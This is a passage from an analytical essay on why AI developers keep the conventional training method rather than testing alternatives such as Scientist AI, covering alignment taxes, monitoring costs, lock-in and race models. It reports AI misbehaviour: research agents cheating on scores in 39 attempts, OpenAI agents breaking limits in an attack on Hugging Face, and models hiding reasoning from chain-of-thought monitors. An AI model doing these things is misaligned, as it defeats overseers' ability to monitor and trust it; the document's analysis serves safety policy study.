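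In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, warns that the company's safety work depends on keeping up with the frontier and would suffer if it lacked computing power, botched a major training run or missed a fundamental change in how people build AI. The risk of missing such a change gives Anthropic a reason to watch alternative designs, but mainly those that promise more capability.

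Pachocki adds that safety and capability have usually advanced together. Training on human ratings was essential to the first AI assistants, and reasoning models gave developers a written chain of thought to monitor. These examples show that capability research can produce safety methods. But no developer is known to have put comparable effort into a different design, so the examples can't establish that one would have produced fewer safety methods.

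Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI systems are becoming better than people at breaking into computers, and he thinks defenders have only a short time to use the best available models to secure critical systems. No alternative design can help with that now. He also writes that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

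Bengio rejects the idea that a particular company or country must stay ahead because its rivals would behave worse. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an appeal to employees that Transformer published on 8 October, he writes that none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. He also says that their safety work has not slowed the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. Even if he is wrong and a company must stay ahead, that does not justify leaving alternative designs untested, because a small team can test one while the company uses the conventional method for its flagship model.

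### Why tools tend to become agents

Customers often want an AI to do work for them, which is a problem for any design that only answers questions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents have both economic and technical advantages over tools.

His economic argument is that people slow the process down. Suppose that a person who checks the AI's work accounts for a fraction h of the total time, and that the AI's own part becomes s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of:

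1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If human checking takes a fraction h of the original time, a faster AI can never speed up the work by a factor of more than 1/h. For example, if checking takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed, while a competitor that removes the person has no such limit. People may also stop improving the result. Branwen says that in "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team, human choices helped at first, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

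Branwen's technical argument is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, run an experiment to settle a question, or spend more computation on a hard problem. It can also do whatever a tool does, by answering questions and taking no other action, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent can learn when acting does not help. The comparison also covers only performance, and a system that can act has more ways to do harm.

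*Tools want to become agents* makes the related argument that a tool asked for the best plan must consider every resource the user controls, including itself. The best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent. A person would still have to carry out that plan, but someone under commercial pressure might well do so.

Defenders of predictors accept that people will build agents. They argue that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, so an agent could consist of a large predictor without goals and a smaller layer that directs it. Bengio has moved to a similar position. He told Wiblin that his earlier presentations had focused too much on systems without agency, and that people are demanding and building agents.

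Branwen's economic argument is a weak objection to the agent that Bengio plans to build on Scientist AI's Predictor, because that agent could work without a person approving each step. The technical argument is harder to answer. The design does not allow developers to train the Predictor on the effects of its own answers, so it would lose some of the active learning that Branwen describes. Nobody has measured how much this would reduce its ability.

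The shift from tools to agents is also partly a business decision. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that companies are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. They also argue that training AI to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent, whatever its engineers intend. If so, restricting what a finished model may do would not be enough, and developers would have to change the training, as Bengio proposes.

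### Faults in an untried design

A new design might fail in ways that nobody has learned to detect. OpenAI writes that lessons from one training method are useful but not definitive for another. A company that changed its method would therefore lose some of what it learned from years of finding faults in conventional models, and its new product might at first be less safe than the old one. Developers state the premises of this argument in their documents, but they rarely apply it to a named alternative.

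Branwen describes several problems that could arise with a system built only to answer questions. An answer could leave out a serious drawback, and people would check answers less carefully as they came to trust the system. A system that searches for good plans might also follow dangerous plans of its own during the search. Branwen considered this mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

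Changing the design could also make existing monitoring tools less useful. OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring the chain of thought to find out how its models behave in new situations. Pachocki explains that the company tries to reward the outcome of the reasoning without judging the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought. When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the company hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable.

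But Pachocki reports that this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable for conventional models too. Their reasoning now mixes with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which developers have to supervise. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down.

He also finds weaknesses in both main kinds of alignment training. Rewarding good behaviour works in typical cases but depends on which situations the training covers. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people while breaking other limits. Teaching good behaviour through pretraining data can fail when later training pushes the model towards very hard goals.

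Developers still know the faults of their present models better than those of Scientist AI, but their next models may be different enough to reduce that advantage. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI and are becoming harder to interpret. In any case, the possibility of hidden faults is a reason to test a new design in a small model before releasing it.

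### AI systems that do alignment research

A newer reason to keep improving conventional models is that AI can now do some of the work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers is holding back alignment. If AI agents can find and test fixes much faster than people, correcting faults in the current method might take less work than avoiding them through a new design.

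The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in models with roughly 2 billion to 7 billion parameters.

| Alignment failure | Behaviour the agents tried to correct |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer to agree with the user |
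| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data or tool output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating something under pressure that the model knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source provided does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine the content |
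| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information inappropriately |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling a lack of knowledge |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then tested the model on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of the safety gap that the method had closed:

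(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A single benchmark without improvement reduced it to zero, so an agent could not succeed by working only on the easy ones. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or using benchmark questions for training.

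According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods. Each had published a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

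Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see their scores and try again. The agents could, and their best result came from about 150 attempts, so it also benefited from luck in noisy scores. For deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human ideas averaged 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

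In an early test on a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 examples, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that produced these scores, and the test covered only the ten failures.

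Chen and colleagues gave the paper version a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents need a benchmark to work on, and nobody can write one for an unnoticed failure. The researchers did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Critics trace reward hacking to that stage, so the study leaves open whether automated fixes could make a new design unnecessary. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. A monitor caught these cases, but it might not catch an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating.

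The hope of using AI to align superintelligence goes much further than this study, and OpenAI says the approach is "not yet proven". The MIRI reply objects that nobody knows how to build an AI system that will reliably try to solve alignment, because building one would itself require a solution. Bengio likewise told Wiblin that companies should not let untrusted AI design the next generation of AI. People still do part of the work. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed human intervention, as Fortune (2026) reported.

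Chen and colleagues' automated research agents mostly refined techniques that were already common. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the researchers accepted only unusual proposals in two further runs, the benchmark scores were as good or better, though results in a separate audit were mixed. Developers could direct such agents to work on alternative training objectives, but otherwise the agents will probably keep improving existing methods.

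### Conviction and interest

All of these arguments support what developers already have a financial reason to do. Bengio suspects that this incentive affects their employees' judgment. In his October appeal, he describes his own motivated reasoning, believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time, until ChatGPT changed his mind.

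Bengio says he does not judge people who stay, and he accepts that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he urges those who put safety first to leave. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September and described colleagues as resigned to the race and trying only to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio has interests too, since he is recruiting for LawZero. He writes that in October Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work.

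A developer's sincere belief in an argument is weak evidence for it, because self-interest can help form views that people hold honestly. The argument may still be correct even if the developer reached it through motivated reasoning.

Statements against a company's interest are more informative. Axios, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Such admissions, like Pachocki's, are hard to explain as ordinary marketing and suggest that both sincerely believe the risk is serious. They do not explain why the companies have not tested alternative designs, a subject Pachocki does not discuss.

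Lobbying is evidence about the companies rather than their employees. In the same Axios article, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. An audit law would also apply to competitors, so fear of falling behind is a poor reason to oppose one, although a company could object to the details of a particular bill.

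Several kinds of evidence could help separate technical disagreement from self-interest. A developer that rejects an alternative on technical grounds should be able to publish the experiment or mathematical flaw that persuaded it. It should hold its own plans to the same standard of proof, and could state in advance which results would make it change its method. Researchers with no financial stake should mostly reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If opinions instead shifted when people joined or left a company, self-interest would be a likelier explanation, though some people leave because they have already changed their minds.

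Developers could use their own tools to test versions of the Scientist AI objective inexpensively. Chen and colleagues' agents, which cost about $4 an hour excluding the chips used for training, could run the tests on the same small models. A company that found no benefit would have evidence for preferring the current method. Such a low price would not explain a company's decision not to run the test.

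## What a change of design costs

Testing an alternative design on a small model takes few resources, but rebuilding a flagship product around one could make it less capable, use more computing power, take time and drive away customers. The alignment tax is the part of this burden that recurs with every model. Leaving the established method also has a one-time switching cost. Developers have accepted substantial overheads for safeguards that fit around the conventional method. They have also changed the method itself within months when the change made their models more capable.

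### Measuring the alignment tax

LessWrong's reference entry *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra cost of making a system aligned, relative to an unaligned alternative. If there is no tax, the aligned system performs just as well, so nobody has a reason to release the unaligned one. At the opposite extreme, aligning the system eliminates all of its performance. The tax can also be negative, when a safety method makes the product better, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls an "alignment subsidy".

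Nobody sells an unaligned frontier model, so a developer choosing between designs would compare the alternative with its current product, including the safeguards. Suppose a conventional model costs 100 units to run and its monitors cost another 20. An alternative that cost 115 units and needed no monitors would be 15% more expensive than the conventional model alone but about 4% cheaper than the model with its monitors. Scientist AI would achieve only part of that saving, because it would still need its guardrail.

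A fair comparison also holds safety constant. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) does this by choosing a test and a maximum acceptable failure rate for each risk. The tax is the capability the model loses when training lowers its failure rate to that maximum. Researchers can express this loss as a drop in test scores or as the equivalent amount of training compute. Failures that the test misses add nothing to the measured tax, so a developer that tests less thoroughly can measure a lower tax even though its model is no safer.

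Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, divided the tax into lost performance, development effort and delay in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post he wrote soon after the launch of ChatGPT. To put lost performance into money, he asked how much extra compute the safer model would need when answering in order to regain its old score. A model that must always make two attempts and keep the better one pays a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts on one task in ten, the extra compute averages 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which counts all four attempts rather than the three additional ones.)

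Development effort includes researchers' time, payments to human raters and the compute for extra training. Delay is the time between finishing pretraining and having a model aligned enough to release. Leike recalled that this delay was about nine months for GPT-3 but had fallen to about three by the time he wrote, because OpenAI could reuse data and code. He did not expect it to keep falling automatically, since more capable models would need new methods for tasks that people struggle to judge.

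Refusals can also drive customers away. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people went on to use those two competitors. Leike presents this only as a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. He thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who connect to a model through software can easily switch suppliers.

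A proposal can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* considers training state-of-the-art systems to have human values. It rates the idea as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not very competitive on date, because the method would probably be hard to get right. Developers would have time for that work if the world changed gradually, but not if it changed suddenly.

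Competition for customers is a poor explanation for not trying an alternative design in systems that a company uses only for its own safety research. In Leike's example, alignment work normally costs 1% of the price of developing a new model, so a tax of 1,000% would raise it to only 11% of that price. A developer could therefore use an expensive design internally and sell something else, though Leike warns that the penalties could compound if each new generation also carried a higher tax.

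### Which costs research can remove

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, distinguished between reducing the alignment tax through research and paying it. According to the EA Forum entry on the term, paying it could mean persuading individual developers to accept it or helping them coordinate. The choice between reducing and paying depends partly on whether the tax comes from immature engineering or from the design itself.

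*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use predictors safely, similarly separates how hard a design is to build from whether the finished system could compete with other AI systems. Research can make a design easier to build, but better engineering alone will not solve the problem if the finished system would still lose badly to its competitors.

Some of Scientist AI's drawbacks could shrink over time, but others are built into the design. Separating facts from claims in trillions of words would be expensive the first time, but later models could reuse much of the work. Better algorithms might also reduce the computation that the Predictor needs to average over explanations. The ban on rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers would remain, because the safety argument depends on it. MONA has a similar built-in restriction, because later success could not add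 to the reward for earlier steps even if the overseer were better informed.

Even a small tax could become large as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* illustrates this with a toy model in which N stands for capability and B for the burden of all the safety corrections. The share of capability left over, which it calls headroom, is:

H = 1 − B / N

If the burden of safety grows in proportion to N^β, the exponent β determines whether safety's share of the budget rises or falls as N grows. Suppose safety now takes up 10% of the budget and N increases a hundredfold. The share falls to 1% if β = 0.5 and rises to about 32% if β = 1.25. The budget is only conceptual, since corrections do not occupy a fixed portion of a neural network. The arithmetic still gives developers a reason to test an alternative at several sizes, because one result from a small model cannot show whether the share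 will rise or fall.

### The tax in months

Developers compete on time, so it helps to convert the tax into a delay. Suppose that the compute used to train frontier models grows by a factor g each year, and that a safer design needs k times as much compute for equal capability. A developer using that design trails by the time t that frontier compute takes to grow k-fold:

g^t = k, so t = ln k / ln g

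If compute grows fivefold each year and a design needs three times as much of it, the delay is ln 3 / ln 5, or 0.68 years (about eight months).

| Compute needed for equal capability | Delay if frontier compute grows fourfold a year | Delay if it grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.6 months | 1.4 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 5 months |
| 3 times | 9.5 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 17 months |
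| 100 times | 40 months | 34 months |

If k stays constant from year to year, so does the delay. A developer paying a threefold compute penalty would stay about eight months behind. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute, which would put a developer roughly three to four years behind even with fivefold growth.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, has estimated that the compute used for frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Companies rarely publish the figures for their newest models, so estimates of recent growth rely heavily on inference. A developer might avoid the delay by buying more chips, in which case the change of design would cost it money rather than time.

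The calculation leaves out better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given result. If they cut that requirement to a third each year while physical compute grew fivefold, effective compute would grow fifteenfold and the delay would shrink from eight months to about five. But this assumes that improvements made for conventional models also work on the new design. If they don't, the new design could fall further behind each year.

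The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, is another way to estimate the delay. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the top score was growing by about 15 points a year. In September 2026, it put the growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. A design that lost three points would therefore trail by about 10 weeks at the older rate and 11 weeks at the newer one.

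A model stays at the top of the index for a median of about seven weeks. The top score rises by roughly two points in that time, so a three-point loss would often drop a new leader to second place. The median depends on the timing of recent releases, and a company can end its own model's lead by releasing a better one. Losing the lead also wouldn't necessarily mean losing customers, because buyers care about price and reliability too, which benchmark scores don't capture well.

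Nobody has measured the most important inputs. Bengio and colleagues have not published a compute penalty for Scientist AI, and the small MONA experiments do not show how many index points a frontier model would lose. The threefold and three-point figures are examples, chosen to show how much a fairly modest penalty could affect a company's position.

Developers accept some delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. At 15 points a year, the top score rises by about 0.6 points in that time. The company also said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's newer safety requirements slow releases.

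### Training on human feedback

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports the best-known early measurement of an alignment tax. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human feedback to follow instructions, and the first version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, scored lower than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax and removed most of it by mixing some of the original pretraining into the new training.

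Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 that pretraining GPT-3 took. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. Leike roughly guessed that the whole development cost, including staff and human raters, was 5% to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3.

In return, OpenAI got a much better product for customers who wanted a model to follow instructions. Human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, more than 100 times as many. As Leike points out, this comparison doesn't account for legitimate requests that the model refuses, but for most uses the alignment tax of human feedback was clearly negative.

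### Classifiers against weapons misuse

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers offered customers much less. They are separate models that screen conversations, mainly to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

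*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), published a year later, describes a system that needs less computing power. A simple detector checks every exchange using the model's internal activity, and the second stage is a larger classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system refused 0.05% of production queries. Testers found no single jailbreak that drew answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

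The paper's figure of 3.5% for the new system's compute overhead is relative to the previous classifier system, not to Claude. If the new classifiers use 3.5% of the previous system's compute, and that system added 23.7%, the new ones add about 0.8%. This is an estimate, since the underlying models have changed. The refusal figures aren't strictly comparable either, because the first is an increase and the second is a share of all queries.

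Research evidently made this overhead much smaller, but it was still nearly a quarter when Anthropic developed the classifiers. The classifiers allowed the company to offer a capable model to the public while limiting a severe kind of misuse. They did not change the model itself or make Claude better at its work.

### Keeping the chain of thought readable

Another safety measure is to avoid grading a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, described reading the chain of thought as an imperfect but promising way to detect an intention to misbehave. To protect this form of monitoring, OpenAI has a policy against such grading.

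The rule needs no extra compute, but it gives up a possible source of training feedback. The related decision to hide the chain of thought from users also helped OpenAI commercially by making it harder for other companies to train models on OpenAI's reasoning. Pachocki calls this a secondary reason for the decision.

OpenAI nevertheless broke its rule by accident. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company disclosed that some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, had graded the chain of thought. A new automated system found the errors. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, mostly agreed in its review. Even a rule with almost no downside requires a company to check a large and complicated training process.

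Preserving readable reasoning may become more expensive. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers trained models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and tested how well a monitor could use the models' reasoning to predict aspects of their behaviour, such as whether they had cheated. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

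OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra compute needed to keep capability the same when choosing the smaller model and the small loss of capability if the compute budget stays the same. It wrote that developers might eventually have to accept this tax to deploy models safely. The size of the tax in ordinary use is uncertain, because the researchers trained each model only once and tested capability only in mathematics, science and coding.

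In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring. But in September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which calls the decline in monitorability "substantial".

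OpenAI released Astra anyway, with monitors on all external use that involves tools. In August, it had estimated that its internal monitoring took roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. Accepting the monitorability tax instead would have meant a less capable or slower product, while monitoring allowed OpenAI to keep its most capable model by using more compute.

### Why developers adopted these measures

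| Measure | Known cost | Effect on the conventional method | Benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Under 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute, plus staff and raters | Adds a stage after pretraining | A product that customers clearly preferred |
| Weapons classifiers | 23.7% more compute at first, probably much less now | None | Wider release of capable models |
| Not grading the chain of thought | A possible source of training feedback | Restricts one part of reinforcement learning | A better view of faults during development |
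| Monitoring tool use | Roughly 20% of the compute being monitored | None | Earlier warning of damaging behaviour |

Low overhead does not fully explain these choices. The overheads of the first classifiers and of OpenAI's current monitoring are both well above the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive. Commercial benefit explains the adoption of human feedback very well, but the other measures mostly protect against harm and embarrassment.

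All four are separable in the sense that a developer could add each one without replacing its pretrained models, chips or main training process. Human feedback does change the model's weights, but if any of the four had failed, the company could have removed it or returned to an earlier model. A developer can't back out of an alternative pretraining objective this way, because it would learn whether the objective works at full scale only after paying for a very large training run.

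MONA is a partial exception to this pattern. It is also separable, but it can make a model worse at its tasks, whereas the main drawback of classifiers and monitors is the extra compute they use. Developers seem more willing to use extra compute for safety than to accept a less capable model, but five measures, four adopted and one apparently not, are too few to establish a rule.

### How switching costs preserve an established method

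The economist Brian Arthur explained how a technology can stay dominant even when an alternative might have been better. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he considered technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them. Engineers gain experience, for example, and suppliers develop better parts. In a simple version of his model, technology A is worth a to a new adopter before anyone has used it, technology B is worth b, and each earlier adoption adds r. The new adopter chooses B only if:

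b + r × n_B > a + r × n_A

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B. If B starts out 10 points better and each adoption adds one point, everyone will choose A once it leads by more than 10 adopters, and each choice will extend the lead. In Arthur's full model, people have different preferences and arrive in random order, so a chance run of early adopters can decide which technology wins.

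Developers have much more experience with the conventional way of building AI than with the alternatives. They have software that reliably trains conventional models across many thousands of chips, staff who know how the training runs fail, and years of test results for comparison. A new design would have to be good enough to make up for losing some of these advantages. The loss might be temporary, but the first developer to switch would bear most of it.

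Other economists doubt that lock-in often preserves a clearly inferior technology. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that if a better alternative is known and worth the cost of changing, someone can usually profit from organising the change. For instance, a company that owned the alternative could sell it cheaply at first and recover the money later. This objection works best when customers receive the benefits and will pay for them. It is less convincing for a design that mainly reduces risk to the public, because the company would pay for the change while most of the benefit went to people other than its customers.

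Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, applied a related argument to AI in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not the best idea. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had developed many of the important methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became dominant only in the 2010s, after researchers began training them on graphics chips made for video games.

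The hardware problem affects some alternative designs more than others. Current AI chips are very efficient at multiplying large, dense grids of numbers, so a model whose weights are mostly zero, in an irregular pattern, runs little faster on them than a dense one. Scientist AI's Predictor is an ordinary neural network trained with a different objective and differently labelled data, so it could probably run on the same chips. Most of the work of switching to it would be preparing the data and learning how to train it.

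Robin Cowan found a similar pattern in his 1990 study *Nuclear Power Reactors*. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and the first large civilian power station in the United States used a design derived from that programme. Government support and early contracts sold below cost then helped American manufacturers gain experience that their competitors lacked. Some engineers believed gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors could be better for generating electricity, but most of these designs never caught up. Canada kept building heavy-water reactors, so a country willing to support its own industry could still choose a different design.

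Cowan's case shows how a design chosen for one purpose can become the standard for another. Language models may have followed a similar course. Researchers first developed them to process text, and companies now build agents on them. The comparison has limits, because a power station operates for decades, while an AI company trains a new flagship model at least every year or so and could in principle change the design each time.

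### How quickly developers changed for performance

Reasoning models are a test of how much switching costs hold developers back. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and four competitors followed in less than six months. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November, and Google released an experimental one in December. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. In February, xAI added reasoning to Grok 3 and Anthropic added it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

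Those dates make the change look faster than it was. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had its first convincing results in mid-2023, more than a year before the release, and other companies may have started their own research before they saw o1-preview. Still, the episode shows that a successful demonstration can quickly turn a research method into standard practice. It also shows that needing more computation doesn't stop developers from adopting a method when customers can see the result. Reasoning models write far more text for each difficult answer, and developers accepted the extra computation because the answers were better.

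The test is less informative about replacing the conventional method, because developers could start with their existing pretrained models and keep using the same chips. They added much more reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. In Arthur's terms, most of the benefits of earlier adoption carried over. Fewer would carry over to Scientist AI, because its guarantees require a model trained from scratch on relabelled data.

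OpenAI also changed part of the model's architecture when it built Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, explains that part of the model uses a "looped" design. An ordinary transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, passes information through each of its layers once before producing the next piece of text. A looped transformer passes it through some of those layers repeatedly. This lets the model do more work between written words, where a monitor that reads the chain of thought cannot see it.

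Kahn reports that looped models in some studies matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but the saving depends on what researchers hold constant. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs through the same 22 layers twice. It works like a 44-layer model and stores only one set of weights, but it still performs the calculations for all 44 layers. OpenAI has not published the saving for Astra.

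How much the change of design reduced safety is also uncertain. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post, quotes Pachocki as saying that the number of calculation steps in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture. If he is right, OpenAI gave up some possible efficiency for safety, and looping may have contributed little to the fall in Astra's monitorability.

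Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were more worried that once a leading company had used looping, its competitors might copy the method and increase the number of loops. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much step-by-step work a model can do without writing it down, so that companies could disclose the figure for each architecture.

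Academics had studied looped transformers since 2023, about three years before OpenAI used them in its flagship model. The company changed its architecture for efficiency even though the change alarmed some safety researchers. The expense and effort of switching therefore do not prevent frontier developers from changing how their models work, at least when most of their existing data and training methods remain useful. No developer has yet faced the harder choice of whether to replace its pretraining objective with one that has matched the conventional method at scale and whose main advantage is safety.

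## Competition between developers

A developer might refuse to adopt even a proven safer design if competitors would overtake it during the switch. Several economic models support this explanation, and frontier developers have written it into their own safety policies. But the models give different results when the danger is severe and threatens every company. In some, companies keep racing anyway, while in others they would rather stop together and keep racing only because none can be sure that the rest will stop.

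### What makes competition a race

In an ordinary market, companies compete on price, quality and speed, and the company that comes second can still do well. In a race, being first brings a large reward, and a company can move faster by doing less safety work. Drug companies, for example, compete to patent a medicine first, but the second condition mostly doesn't hold for them because regulators prevent them from gaining much time by skipping trials.

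Today's AI market still looks partly like ordinary competition, since developers often lose the lead within weeks yet keep selling their products. The race explanation therefore depends heavily on what developers expect from AGI. If the first company to build AGI could use it to improve its own AI and stay ahead permanently, a lead of a few weeks might be decisive. A developer that did not expect this would have less reason to give up safety for a short lead.

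Companies' reactions to one another could reflect either a race to AGI or a fear of losing customers. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" inside the company and moved resources away from planned products after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks.

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A promise to stop won't hold without enforcement, because each player gains by breaking it. In the stag hunt, by contrast, each player prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. The game is named for two hunters who can catch a stag together, but who will each hunt rabbits alone if they doubt their partner. An agreement to stop can hold in this game without punishment,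 as long as each player is confident that the other is keeping to it.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the likelihood of disaster determines which game the developers are playing. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss from a disaster, and p the probability that building the AI causes one. If nobody builds it, both sides get zero. A developer whose rival has stopped can expect (1 − p)W − pD from building alone, so it prefers to stop as well when:

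p > W / (W + D)

Suppose racing causes a disaster with probability p. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once p exceeds 10%, meaning that each developer should hold back if its rival does. If a disaster would be only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. But a developer whose rival is certain to continue should still race whenever p is below 1, because the rival may cause the disaster anyway and racing offers a chance of winning.

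Some developers' stated preferences fit the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support pausing if all his competitors did too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Neither answer committed the speaker to anything, since nobody was offering such an agreement.

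### Why more rivals mean less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by neglecting safety. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

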